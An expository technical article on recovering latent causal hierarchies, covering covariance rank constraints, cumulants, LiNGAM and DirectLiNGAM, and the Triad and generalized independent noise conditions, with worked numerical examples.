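# Non-Gaussian noise and the generalized independent noise condition in latent hierarchies

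## Latent hierarchies, noise terms and the limits of covariances

Causal discovery means inferring from data, usually without experiments, which variables influence which others. Many methods assume that the researcher has recorded every variable that matters. In practice, the recorded variables, called *observed variables*, are often effects of unrecorded ones, called *latent variables*, which may have latent causes of their own. A causal graph is a *latent hierarchy* if some latent variables have only other latent variables as children (the variables they directly influence). Researchers usually try to recover such a graph from covariances, which leave part of it undetermined. The generalized independent noise (GIN) condition uses non-Gaussian noise to recover more.

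In intelligence testing, for example, a psychologist records scores on vocabulary, puzzles and memory tasks, and the scores correlate. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* describes the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, in which general cognitive ability, or *g*, influences about eight broad abilities, including working memory and processing speed. More than 80 narrow abilities sit below these. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* describes a version in which *g* acts on the broad abilities and has no direct effect on individual tests. The psychologist observes only the scores and wants to recover the layers above them.

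Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has a problem with a similar structure. The *residual stream* is the vector that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, carries from layer to layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A *feature direction* is a direction in that vector space along which the activations vary with some property of the text, such as its being in French. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If a specific feature, say for French legal prose, depends on a general one for French, then the activations correspond to the test scores, with specific features one level up and general features above those. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes raw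 text and images in similar terms, with latent semantic variables behind the words and pixels. The analogy covers only the shape of the graph, and the mathematics below requires much more than that.

### The linear model

Put all the variables, observed and latent, into one vector V. Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, write the model as

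V = BV + E.

The entry of B in row i and column j is the direct effect of variable j on variable i, and it is zero if the graph has no arrow from j to i. The vector E holds one *noise term* for each variable, which is the part of the variable that its parents do not determine. For working memory, this is the part that *g* does not explain, while for a test score it includes luck, fatigue and the quirks of that test. The model assumes that the noise terms are mutually independent, so any dependence between two variables has to come through the arrows.

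Dai and colleagues allow feedback loops, but most work on hierarchies uses a *directed acyclic graph*, in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. The equation then has the solution V = AE, with A = (I − B)⁻¹, which makes each variable a weighted sum of its own noise term and those of its ancestors. *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds the rule that no observed variable is a parent of a latent one. Its example graph has nine latent variables above thirteen observed ones, and the top latent variable has no observed child.

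Methods for locating latent variables rely on *pure children*. These are children of a latent set that are independent of one another, and of everything not descended from the set, given the values of the set. Two vocabulary tests are pure children of verbal ability if, among people of equal verbal ability, neither score helps predict the other or any variable not descended from verbal ability. They are not pure children if both use the same reading passage, or if one also measures speed.

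### Covariances and ranks

The covariance of two variables with mean zero is the average of their product. In the linear model, the covariance matrix of all the variables is Σ = AΩAᵀ, where Ω is the diagonal matrix of noise variances. The researcher can estimate only the part of Σ that belongs to observed variables. *Trek separation for Gaussian graphical models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) computes each entry of Σ from paths in the graph. A *trek* between two variables is a pair of directed paths that start from a common source and end at the two variables. The covariance of the two variables is the sum, over all treks between them, of the source's noise variance multiplied by all the coefficients along both paths.

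A block of the covariance matrix contains the covariances between one group of variables (the rows) and another (the columns). Its *rank* is the number of linearly independent rows. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, works out the simplest informative case, in which X1 to X4 are four measures of one hidden cause H, with Xi = λiH plus noise. The covariance of Xi and Xj, written cij, is then λiλjVar(H). In the block with rows X1 and X4 and columns X2 and X3, each row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 1, although a block of this size can have rank 2. This gives the equation c12c34 = c13c24, which statisticians call a tetrad constraint. The four measures may all depend on one another, so a search for independent pairs would find nothing.

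Statements of this kind are *rank constraints*, and researchers use them to find which variables share hidden causes and how many they share. Sullivant and colleagues proved the general theorem connecting the rank of a block to the treks between its two groups. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) gives it a simple form for latent hierarchies that meet certain structural conditions, where the rank is the size of the smallest set of latent variables that makes the two groups independent when conditioned on. If the block between the pair X1 and X2 and all the other measures has rank 1, one latent variable accounts for everything the pair shares with the rest. *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) works through a three-by-three block in which every trek passes through one of two latent variables, and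 the rank is 2. By testing one block after another, a researcher can sort the measures into clusters, attach the right number of latent parents to each cluster, and then repeat the process one level up.

### Cumulants and excess kurtosis

Covariances use products of two variables at a time. Products of three or four can hold further information, and *cumulants* are a convenient way to arrange it. For a variable X with mean zero, the first few above the mean are

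- κ2 = E[X²], the variance
- κ3 = E[X³], which is zero for symmetric distributions
- κ4 = E[X⁴] − 3E[X²]².

Each cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their cumulants of that order. Multiplying a variable by c multiplies its nth cumulant by cⁿ. *Joint cumulants* extend the idea to several variables. The second-order joint cumulant is the covariance, and the fourth-order one, for variables with mean zero, is E[XYZW] − E[XY]E[ZW] − E[XZ]E[YW] − E[XW]E[YZ]. A joint cumulant is zero if some of its variables are independent of all the rest, which makes cumulants useful for checking independence.

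*Excess kurtosis* is κ4 divided by the square of the variance. It measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, meaning how often it produces values far from its mean. A uniform distribution between −1 and 1 has E[X²] = 1/3 and E[X⁴] = 1/5, so its excess kurtosis is 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. The Gaussian has an excess kurtosis of 0, and the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off more slowly than the Gaussian's, has 3.

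A non-zero excess kurtosis rules out a Gaussian, but a value of zero does not establish one, since other distributions also reach zero. In a sample, a single extreme value can dominate the estimate. For example, nineteen numbers between 0 and 5 and one of 999 give an excess kurtosis of about 15. Adding variables together also moves it toward zero. The sum of ten independent Laplace variables of equal variance has an excess kurtosis of 0.3, a tenth of the value for one of them. Observed variables in the linear model are sums of noise terms, so they can look closer to Gaussian than the noise that produced them.

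The Gaussian is the only distribution whose cumulants above second order are all zero. The joint cumulants of jointly Gaussian variables are also zero above second order, so their means and covariances determine the whole distribution.

### Two graphs, one covariance matrix

If two causal graphs can produce the same means and covariances, Gaussian data cannot distinguish between them. A larger sample gives more precise estimates of the covariances, but both graphs still fit them.

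The smallest latent example has two latent variables, L1 and L2, and four observed ones. X1 and X2 are children of L1, with coefficients a1 and a2; X3 and X4 are children of L2, with coefficients a3 and a4. Each observed variable has its own noise term. Latent variables have no natural units, so we can scale L1 and L2 to have variance 1. The only question is which way the arrow between L1 and L2 points.

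| | L1 → L2 | L2 → L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for L1 | L1 = E1 | L1 = bL2 + E1′ |
| Equation for L2 | L2 = bL1 + E2 | L2 = E2′ |
| Noise variances for L1, L2 | 1, 1 − b² | 1 − b², 1 |
| Covariance of L1 and L2 | b | b |

In both graphs, X1 and X2 have covariance a1a2, and X3 and X4 have covariance a3a4. The covariance of a pair from different clusters also includes the factor b, so for X1 and X3 it is a1a3b. The variances agree too if each measure's noise term has the same variance in both graphs. Each graph can therefore produce any covariance matrix that the other can, with the same b and the same coefficients. As a result, the best fits of L1 → L2 and L2 → L1 to any sample's covariances are equally good.

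A numerical example shows how much can be determined from the covariances. Suppose the coefficients are 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7, and b = 0.5. The covariance is then 0.40 within the first cluster and 0.63 within the second. The four covariances across the clusters are 0.36 (X1 with X3), 0.28 (X1 with X4), 0.225 (X2 with X3) and 0.175 (X2 with X4). Since 0.36 × 0.175 = 0.28 × 0.225 = 0.063, the block between the clusters has rank 1. Wrongly grouping X1 with X3 and X2 with X4 gives a block of rank 2, so the rank distinguishes the correct grouping from this one. The strength of the link can also be recovered, since 0.063 divided by 0.40 × 0.63 is 0.25, which is b². But the covariances don't reveal the link's direction, because every trek between the clusters runs through both L1 and L2 whichever way the arrow points.

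The reversed graph is valid only if its noise term, E1′ = L1 − bL2, is independent of L2. Its covariance with L2 is b − b = 0, which implies independence if the variables are jointly Gaussian. Without Gaussianity, the noise term can still depend on L2, and a method that uses only covariances will not detect this dependence. Xie and colleagues say that tetrad-based methods may fail to identify the direction between latent variables because they rely on this second-order information.

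Zhang, Chen and Moustaki (2026), in *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models*, proved the general result for Gaussian models in which the researcher already knows which measures belong to which latent variables. If no coefficients happen to cancel, the covariances determine the graph among the latent variables up to its *Markov equivalence class*, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Every graph in the class can reproduce the observed covariances with the same measurement model. Two measures per latent variable are enough for the theorem if each latent variable correlates with another, as in the example above.

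Covariances can still determine the direction of some arrows. Zhang and colleagues take three latent variables in which the first and second have a correlation of 0.6, the second and third 0.5, and the first and third 0.3. Because 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the first and third are independent given the second. A chain in either direction fits these correlations, and so does a graph in which the second variable causes the other two. A graph with both arrows pointing into the second variable does not fit, because it would make the correlation between the first and third zero. If that correlation had been zero, both arrows would have been recoverable.

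The undetermined arrow directions matter to anyone who wants to intervene. Ni considers the same three graphs for variables X, Y and W. If the true graph is the chain from X through Y to W, with coefficients b and c, raising X by one unit raises W by bc. In the other two graphs, raising X has no effect on W. Anyone designing a working memory training programme to improve reasoning needs to know whether working memory affects reasoning, and they can't determine this from correlations between test scores.

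Covariances sometimes cannot show whether a hierarchy has a top level. *Sex/gender differences in general cognitive abilities* fitted several models to scores on the Leiter-3, a nonverbal intelligence test. A model with *g* above three narrower factors fitted very well, with coefficients of 0.89, 0.76 and 0.68 from *g* to the factors. A model with three correlated factors and no *g* fitted exactly as well. Three coefficients can reproduce the three correlations between the factors exactly, so the good fit did not favor the model with *g* over the one without it.

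Outside knowledge can settle some directions, and the method of Zhang and colleagues lets a researcher use it, for instance by forbidding arrows from later variables to earlier ones. Assuming equal noise variances can also resolve the Gaussian ambiguity, but it is of little help here. Ni explains that a linear Gaussian graph is fully recoverable if all noise terms have the same variance and every variable is observed, because variables without parents have the smallest variance and each further variable adds noise to what it inherits. The assumption depends on units of measurement, and researchers choose the units of latent variables themselves. Ng and colleagues proved that if a graph of this kind can produce a covariance matrix with some set of latent noise variances, it can also produce that matrix with all of them equal to one. L1 → L2 and L2 → L1 can therefore both produce the same covariances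 with equal latent noise variances, so the assumption rules out neither.

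## How non-Gaussian noise reveals causal direction, 1953–2011

In the example with two clusters, reversing the arrow between L1 and L2 produced a noise term that was uncorrelated with L2 but could still depend on it. A theorem that Darmois and Skitovich published in separate papers in 1953 shows when the dependence must occur. Shimizu, Inazumi and colleagues (2011), in *DirectLiNGAM*, state it for independent random variables s1, …, sq and two linear combinations of them,

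y1 = α1s1 + … + αqsq and y2 = β1s1 + … + βqsq.

If y1 and y2 are independent, then every si whose coefficients αi and βi are both non-zero is Gaussian. So y1 and y2 are dependent if even one non-Gaussian variable has non-zero coefficients in both combinations.

The covariance of y1 and y2, by contrast, can be zero even when they share variables, because it is the sum of the terms αiβiVar(si), and positive and negative terms can cancel. Least-squares regression sets its coefficient so that they cancel, so the residual is always uncorrelated with the predictor. By the theorem, cancellation cannot produce independence unless the shared variables are Gaussian. In the linear model, every variable and every residual is a linear combination of noise terms. If those noise terms are non-Gaussian, a residual that is independent of the predictor shares no noise term with it.

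### A worked example

Let X and e be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + e, so that X causes Y. X has variance 1, Y has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Regressing Y on X gives a coefficient of 1 and leaves the residual Y − X = e. Regressing X on Y gives a coefficient of 1/2 and leaves the residual X − Y/2 = (X − e)/2. The pair (X, e) has four equally likely outcomes.

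| X | e | Y | Residual of Y on X | Residual of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The residual of Y on X is 1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the value of X, so it is independent of X. The residual of X on Y is uncorrelated with Y, since their product is zero in every row. But this residual is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, and 1 or −1 when Y is 0, so its size depends on Y. It therefore cannot be an independent noise term, and the model in which Y causes X fails.

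A fourth-order joint cumulant detects the dependence between Y and R, the residual from regressing X on Y. The joint cumulant of R, R, Y and Y is E[R²Y²] − E[R²]E[Y²] − 2E[RY]² = 0 − 1/2 × 2 − 0 = −1. This is a quarter of the sum of the fourth cumulants of X and e, which are −2 each. If X and e were closer to Gaussian, the joint cumulant would be closer to zero and detecting it would require a larger sample.

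Now let X and e be independent Gaussians with variance 1. The variances, the covariance and both regressions are the same as before. This time R and Y are jointly Gaussian and uncorrelated, so they are independent. R has mean 0 and variance 1/2 whatever the value of Y. The equation X = Y/2 + R is then as valid a linear model as Y = X + e.

In the model Y = bX + e with b not zero, the asymmetry disappears only if X and e are both Gaussian. Y and the residual from regressing X on Y both have non-zero coefficients on X and e, so the reversed model fails if either X or e is non-Gaussian.

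### LiNGAM and independent component analysis

*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) extended this result to any number of variables. Its model, LiNGAM, is the linear model V = BV + E with an acyclic graph, independent non-Gaussian noise terms and no latent common causes. Under these assumptions the data determine all of B, including the direction and coefficient of every arrow.

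The method relies on *independent component analysis* (ICA), which searches for directions along which the data are as non-Gaussian as possible. In the solution V = AE, the observed variables are mixtures of independent noise terms. Mixing tends to bring distributions closer to Gaussian (in the example, X has an excess kurtosis of −2 and Y of −1), so the least Gaussian directions each isolate a single noise term. With enough data, ICA can recover A except for the order and scale of its columns. It fails when the noise is Gaussian, because many matrices A then give the same covariances.

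ICA returns the rows of A's inverse in an arbitrary order, each multiplied by an unknown constant. Finding the causal graph requires the correct order and scale, which Shimizu and colleagues recovered by assuming that the graph is acyclic. The inverse of A is I − B, which has ones on its diagonal. In the example, with one column for X and one for Y, ICA might return the rows (−3, 3) and (2, 0), which correspond to 3e and 2X. This order puts a zero on the diagonal, so it must be wrong. Swapping the rows and dividing each by its diagonal entry gives (1, 0) and (−1, 1). Subtracting this matrix from the identity gives B, whose only non-zero entry is the effect of X on Y, which is 1. Shimizu and colleagues proved that for any acyclic graph exactly one order of the rows avoids zeros on the diagonal. Estimates from real data contain no exact zeros, so their algorithm chooses the order that best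 avoids small diagonal entries.

In simulations with five variables and 1,000 samples, the method found 90.5% of the true arrows and wrongly included 12.3% of the absent ones. With 10,000 samples, these figures were 97.1% and 7.4%. The method did worse with ten variables and 1,000 samples, finding 80.6% of the true arrows and wrongly including 22.0% of the absent ones.

LiNGAM did much worse on real data. Shimizu and colleagues cut 22 economic and environmental time series into short windows and checked whether LiNGAM put the values in the right temporal order. It gave the correct order for five series and the exact reverse for nine, found no effects in one, and gave inconsistent results for the other seven. The researchers had chosen the series for variety and expected some to violate the assumptions. For example, a value just before a window can influence two values inside it and so act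 as a latent common cause. They also expected either order to be possible for a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus noise, and the price of IBM stock behaved this way. But in the nine reversed cases, repeated runs agreed on the wrong order, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that the assumptions hold.

Methods based purely on ICA also have difficulty with data that are partly Gaussian. *Causal Discovery of Linear Acyclic Models with Arbitrary Distributions* (2008) combines ICA with conditional independence tests to recover the structure in many of these cases.

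### DirectLiNGAM and the independent noise condition

Most ICA algorithms improve an initial guess step by step, and a bad guess can lead them to a wrong solution. DirectLiNGAM instead uses a fixed number of regressions. Shimizu and colleagues used the Darmois–Skitovich theorem to prove the lemma behind it, which states that a variable has no parents if and only if it is independent of every residual left by regressing another variable on it.

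One half of the lemma holds because a variable without parents consists only of its own noise term, and regressing the other variables on it removes that term from them completely. The other half concerns a variable Xj that has parents. Xj must correlate with at least one parent, and regressing that parent on Xj leaves a residual containing Xj's noise term. Xj contains the same non-Gaussian term, so by the theorem Xj and the residual are dependent.

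The algorithm finds a variable without parents, removes its effect from the rest, and repeats the process on the residuals. Shimizu and colleagues give an example with three variables:

- X2 = E2
- X1 = 1.5X2 + E1
- X3 = 0.8X1 − 1.5X2 + E3

X2 passes the test, so it comes first. Regressing the other two variables on X2 leaves E1 for X1 and 0.8E1 + E3 for X3. Of these residuals, E1 passes the test, because regressing 0.8E1 + E3 on it leaves E3. The order is therefore X2, X1, X3. Ordinary regression of each variable on the earlier ones then gives the coefficients.

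With infinite data that fit the model exactly, this procedure always gives the right answer. In practice, the algorithm estimates how dependent each variable is on its residuals and picks the least dependent one. On simulated sparse graphs with 100 variables and 2,000 samples, the median distance between the estimated and true coefficient matrices was 2.35, compared with 36.52 for the version based on ICA. However, the median computing time was 19.9 hours, compared with 1.16 minutes for the ICA version.

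Shimizu and colleagues also tried both methods on video measurements of a double pendulum, in which the angles of the two limbs should mainly determine their angular speeds. DirectLiNGAM found arrows from the angles to the speeds. It also found an arrow from the upper angle to the lower one, which was hard to interpret but explained only 1% of the lower angle's variance. The ICA version's estimates varied so much across resampled data that none of its arrows was statistically significant. DirectLiNGAM assumes linear relations, and the true ones are probably non-linear. It still did well here, but this was a single system with four variables.

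Xie and colleagues state the property behind these regressions as the *independent noise (IN) condition*. Let Y be one variable and Z a set of others, with all variables in the model observed. The pair (Z, Y) satisfies the IN condition if the residual from regressing Y on Z is independent of Z. In a linear non-Gaussian model, this happens exactly when two things are true of the graph:

- every variable in Z comes before Y in the causal order
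- no variable outside Z is a common cause of Y and a member of Z.

In the three-variable example with X3 as Y, the condition fails if Z contains only X1, because X2 causes both X1 and X3. Adding X2 to Z leaves the residual E3, and the condition holds. It also holds if Z contains only X2, because X1 lies on a path from X2 to X3 and does not cause X2.

### What a latent common cause does to the test

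A latent common cause cannot be added to Z. Suppose L causes both X1 and X2, with X1 = L + E1 and X2 = L + E2, where L, E1 and E2 are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Regressing X2 on X1 gives a coefficient of 1/2 and the residual L/2 − E1/2 + E2. The residual and X1 both contain L and E1, so by the theorem they are dependent. When X1 is 2 or −2, the residual is either 1 or −1, but when X1 is 0, it is −2, 0 or 2. Regressing X1 on X2 also leaves a dependent residual, because the two variables have symmetrical roles.

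Failure in both directions rules out a simple arrow from either variable to the other, but it does not reveal how many latent variables there are or how they are connected. Salehkaleybar, Ghassami and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models in the Presence of Latent Variables*, point out that even when X1 causes X2, regressing X2 on X1 leaves a dependent residual if L also affects both. The only variable without parents is then L, which is latent. DirectLiNGAM would still return an order, because it selects the variable *most* independent of its residuals, even if none is actually independent. This problem is pervasive in a latent hierarchy because the observed variables are correlated through latent causes.

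### Overcomplete ICA

One response was to use *overcomplete* ICA, which allows more noise terms than observed variables. If some variables are latent, the observed ones still satisfy X = AE, but A has more columns than rows. With enough data, overcomplete ICA can recover the columns of A up to order and scale, provided that no two are proportional. Hoyer, Shimizu and colleagues (2008) used it to estimate causal effects between observed variables without knowing beforehand whether latent variables exist.

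But nobody knows which columns belong to latent variables. In *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, an earlier account of the method, Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen try every way of dividing the columns into observed and latent and keep the divisions that give a valid acyclic graph. There are four divisions for three observed variables and one latent variable, and 497,420 for the thirteen observed and nine latent variables in Xie and colleagues' example graph.

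Sometimes more than one division is valid. Let X1 = L + E1 and X2 = X1 + L + E2, so that raising X1 by one unit raises X2 by one. Substituting for X1 gives X2 = 2L + E1 + E2. L and E1 both enter X1 with coefficient 1, and we cannot tell from the data which of them is the latent variable. If we exchange their labels, the same data fit X2 = 2X1 − L + E2, where the effect of X1 is 2. Hoyer and colleagues conjectured that this ambiguity arises exactly when a latent variable affects an observed variable and otherwise affects only that variable's descendants. Salehkaleybar and colleagues later proved that if no effects cancel exactly, the causal order of the observed variables is still recoverable, though the sizes of the effects may not be.

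The 2008 method of Hoyer and colleagues is also limited for hierarchies, because it was designed to find effects among observed variables and does not reconstruct arrows between latent ones. It first reduces every graph to a *canonical* form in which no latent variable has parents. If L1 → L2, with X1 and X2 measuring L1 and X3 and X4 measuring L2, the canonical form has two unconnected latent variables, one affecting all four measures and the other affecting only X3 and X4. If the arrow is reversed, the second latent variable affects only X1 and X2 instead. The direction is therefore still visible in A, and later work on mixing matrices uses such patterns.

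Estimating A was also hard in practice. In the earlier account, Hoyer and colleagues demonstrated it on simulated data with three observed variables and one latent variable, and they supplied the noise distributions in advance. They knew of no reliable method for high dimensions.

### Directions between latent factors

Shimizu, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2008), in *Estimation of linear non-Gaussian acyclic models for latent factors*, addressed the arrows between latent variables. Measurement noise would make DirectLiNGAM fail if it were run on one test score per ability. Suppose L2 = bL1 + E2, and a test of L1 gives X1 = L1 + ε1, where L1 has variance 1 and ε1 has variance 0.25. If a test measures L2 with coefficient 1, regressing its score on X1 gives a coefficient of 0.8b instead of b. The residual then contains 0.2bL1 and −0.8bε1. Both L1 and ε1 are also in X1, so the IN condition fails even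 though the direction is right.

Their method separates the two levels of the model, f = Bf + d for the latent factors and x = Gf + e for the measures:

1. An existing algorithm based on covariances finds which measures are pure children of which factor.
2. Factor analysis estimates G, the coefficients from factors to measures.
3. ICA estimates A = G(I − B)⁻¹, the matrix that connects the factors' noise terms d to the measures.
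4. Combining A and G gives I − B with its rows in an unknown order and scale, and the LiNGAM steps recover B.

Shimizu and colleagues showed that B is fully determined if the factors' noise terms are non-Gaussian, no effects cancel exactly and each factor has at least three pure observed children. The measurement noise e may be Gaussian. Under these conditions, L1 → L2 can be distinguished from L2 → L1, which is not possible from covariances alone. The earlier example would need a third measure in each cluster to meet them.

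The third step requires a form of ICA that allows for measurement noise, and existing algorithms for it were too slow for large problems. The researchers instead reduced the measures to their principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and applied ordinary ICA. This approximation is reasonable if measurement noise is small or each factor has many measures. They tested it in simulations with four factors, 24 measures and 1,000 samples. Each factor had four pure measures, and the other eight measures depended on all four factors. Most estimated coefficients were close to the true ones.

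The requirement for three observed children excludes most latent variables above the lowest latent layer of a hierarchy. For example, the method cannot locate *g* if *g* has no direct effect on individual tests. The broad abilities below *g* then have a latent common cause, which violates the assumptions of the LiNGAM step, just as latent abilities violate them when LiNGAM is applied to test scores.

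## From triads to the generalized independent noise condition, 2019–2020

In the earlier example with L2 = bL1 + E2, regressing a measure of L2 on X1, a noisy measure of L1, gave a coefficient of 0.8b instead of b, so part of L1 remained in the residual. In *Triad Constraints for Learning Causal Structure of Latent Variables*, Cai, Xie and colleagues (2019) used a third observed variable to get the right coefficient.

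### The Triad constraint

The regression coefficient is too small because the formula divides by the variance of X1, which includes X1's measurement noise. Suppose X2 is a second measure of L1 and X3 is a measure of L2, both with coefficient 1. The measurement noise in X1 is independent of X2, so the covariance of X1 and X2 is the variance of L1, which is 1. The covariance of X3 and X2 is b. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives exactly b, and L1 cancels in X3 − bX1. This leaves L2's noise term and the measurement noise of X1 and X3. X2 contains none of these, so X3 − bX1 is independent of X2.

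In general, Cai and colleagues define the *pseudo-residual* of Xi and Xj relative to a reference variable Xk as

Xi − [Cov(Xi, Xk) / Cov(Xj, Xk)] Xj.

The pseudo-residual is always uncorrelated with Xk. If it is also independent of Xk, the three variables satisfy the *Triad constraint*. Work on instrumental variables uses similar quantities to estimate effects, but as far as Cai and colleagues knew, nobody had used the independence of such quantities to learn about latent variables.

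Two pure measures of the same latent variable satisfy the constraint with any other observed variable as the reference, because their pseudo-residual contains only measurement noise. Cai and colleagues proved a converse for models in which every latent variable has at least two pure children. In these models, a set of correlated variables shares one latent parent if every pair in the set satisfies the constraint with each variable outside the set as the reference.

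The constraint can also reveal the direction of an arrow between La and Lb if they have no common cause. When applied to one measure of La and two of Lb, with one of Lb's measures as the reference, the constraint fails if La causes Lb and holds if Lb causes La. With jointly Gaussian data it holds in both cases, because uncorrelated variables are then independent.

### The GIN condition

A combination of two variables has only one adjustable weight, apart from its overall scale, so in general it can cancel only one latent variable. Suppose three measures depend on two latent variables:

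- X1 = L1 + L2 + e1
- X2 = L1 + 2L2 + e2
- X3 = 2L1 + L2 + e3

No combination of two of these measures removes both L1 and L2, but −3X1 + X2 + X3 does. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Independent Noise Condition for Estimating Latent Variable Causal Graphs*, extended the Triad constraint to combinations of any number of variables.

Let Y and Z be vectors of observed variables with mean zero in a linear non-Gaussian acyclic model. Find a vector of weights ω, not all zero, such that

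ωᵀE[YZᵀ] = 0.

The matrix E[YZᵀ] contains the covariances between the variables in Y and those in Z, so this equation makes the *surrogate combination* ωᵀY uncorrelated with every variable in Z. The pair (Z, Y) satisfies the *generalized independent noise (GIN) condition* if ωᵀY is also statistically independent of Z.

In the example, Y is {X1, X2, X3}, and Z could contain two more variables, X4 and X5, that depend on L1 and L2 in different proportions. This gives two equations for three weights, and their only solution, up to scale, is (−3, 1, 1). The researcher can find it from the covariances between observed variables alone, without knowing the coefficients of L1 and L2.

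A suitable ω always exists if Y has more variables than Z. Otherwise, it exists only if the rank of E[YZᵀ] is smaller than the number of variables in Y, so the GIN condition then includes a rank constraint. Sampling error usually prevents an exact solution in this case, so a program has to use the ω that comes closest.

### Why the surrogate combination is independent

Xie and colleagues gave four conditions that together guarantee GIN. Let S be a vector of s latent variables, and write

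Y = AS + E_Y and Z = BS + E_Z,

where A and B are matrices of coefficients, and E_Y and E_Z are the parts of Y and Z left over after subtracting AS and BS. The conditions are:

1. Y contains more than s variables.
2. E_Y is independent of S.
3. E_Y is independent of E_Z.
4. The matrix E[SZᵀ], which contains the covariances between S and Z, has rank s.

The proof starts from the covariances between Y and Z. Substituting for Y gives E[YZᵀ] = A E[SZᵀ] + E[E_Y Zᵀ]. Z consists of BS and E_Z, and conditions 2 and 3 make E_Y uncorrelated with both, so the last term is zero. The equation for ω therefore becomes ωᵀA E[SZᵀ] = 0.

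The s entries of ωᵀA are the weights of the s latent variables in ωᵀY. By the equation, the sum of the rows of E[SZᵀ], weighted by these entries, is zero. The rows are linearly independent by condition 4, so every weight must be zero. Any combination of Y that is uncorrelated with Z therefore cancels all of S.

Condition 1 ensures that such a combination exists. A has one row for each variable in Y but only s columns, so its rows are linearly dependent, and some non-zero ω gives ωᵀA = 0.

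With S cancelled, ωᵀY equals ωᵀE_Y, which conditions 2 and 3 make independent of Z = BS + E_Z. Strictly, this requires E_Y to be independent of S and E_Z *jointly*, not just of each separately. For example, let S and E_Z be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let E_Y be their product. E_Y is independent of each of them, but if S + E_Z is 2 or −2, E_Y must be 1. In a linear non-Gaussian model, separate independence is enough. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, independent combinations share no noise terms, so E_Y has none in common with S or E_Z and is therefore independent of them jointly.

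Condition 4 requires Z to contain at least s variables. If Z contained only X4 in the earlier example, there would be one equation for three weights, and most of its solutions would not cancel both L1 and L2. Xie and colleagues also assume that A has rank s. The proof above does not need this assumption, but with it the rank of E[YZᵀ] is exactly s, so the covariances reveal how many latent variables the combination has to cancel.

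None of the conditions requires E_Z to be independent of S, so Z may contain variables that lie upstream of S. Suppose L1 causes L2, Y contains two measures of L2, and Z contains one measure of L1. We can take S to be L2 and B to be zero, so that E_Z is the whole measure of L1. E_Z then correlates with L2, but the surrogate combination still contains only the measurement noise of the two variables in Y, so GIN holds.

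### Triad and IN as special cases

The Triad constraint is GIN with two variables in Y and one in Z. The equation for the weights is then ωi Cov(Xi, Xk) + ωj Cov(Xj, Xk) = 0. Setting ωi to 1 gives the pseudo-residual.

The IN condition is the special case of GIN in which Y consists of all the variables in Z plus one other observed variable, W. If W has weight 1 and Z has weights −c, the equation becomes E[WZᵀ] = cᵀE[ZZᵀ], whose solution c is the vector of least-squares regression coefficients. The surrogate combination is therefore the residual from regressing W on Z, and GIN holds exactly when this residual is independent of Z. W cannot have weight zero, because the combination of Z would then be uncorrelated with every variable in Z and so have zero variance.

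The 2020 paper misstated one half of this equivalence, and Xie and colleagues corrected it in 2024. In the proof's notation, IN is the case where S is Z and E_Z is zero, so the researcher observes the common causes without measurement noise.

### Finding the direction between two latent variables

Consider again two latent variables with two measures each, the smallest example in which covariances could not determine the direction. Let L2 = L1 + ε2, and let

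- X1 = L1 + e1 and X2 = L1 + e2
- X3 = L2 + e3 and X4 = L2 + e4.

L1 and the noise term ε2 both have variance 1, so L2 has variance 2. The measurement noise terms e1 to e4 can have any variances. The set Y = {X1, X3} contains one measure of each latent variable, and each remaining measure serves as Z in turn.

| | Z = {X2} | Z = {X4} |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of X1 with Z | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of X3 with Z | 1 | 2 |
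| Surrogate combination | X1 − X3 | X1 − X3/2 |
| The combination in noise terms | −ε2 + e1 − e3 | L1/2 − ε2/2 + e1 − e3/2 |
| Z in noise terms | L1 + e2 | L1 + ε2 + e4 |
| Shared terms | none | L1 and ε2 |

X1 − X3 shares no noise term with X2, so it is independent of X2 and GIN holds. X1 − X3/2 is uncorrelated with X4, because L1 contributes 1/2 to their covariance and ε2 contributes −1/2. But it shares L1 and ε2 with X4, so by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem it depends on X4 if either L1 or ε2 is non-Gaussian.

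A fourth-order joint cumulant measures this dependence. Only noise terms that appear in both variables contribute to it, and each contributes its own fourth cumulant multiplied by its four coefficients. Let L1 and ε2 both have fourth cumulant κ. The joint cumulant of two copies of X1 − X3/2 and two copies of X4 is then

(1/2)² × 1² × κ + (−1/2)² × 1² × κ = κ/2.

Squaring removes the minus sign, so the two contributions add instead of cancelling. If L1 and ε2 equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, κ is −2 and the joint cumulant is −1. If they are Laplace variables with variance 1, κ is 3 and the joint cumulant is 1.5. For Gaussians, the joint cumulant is zero, and GIN holds with either choice of Z.

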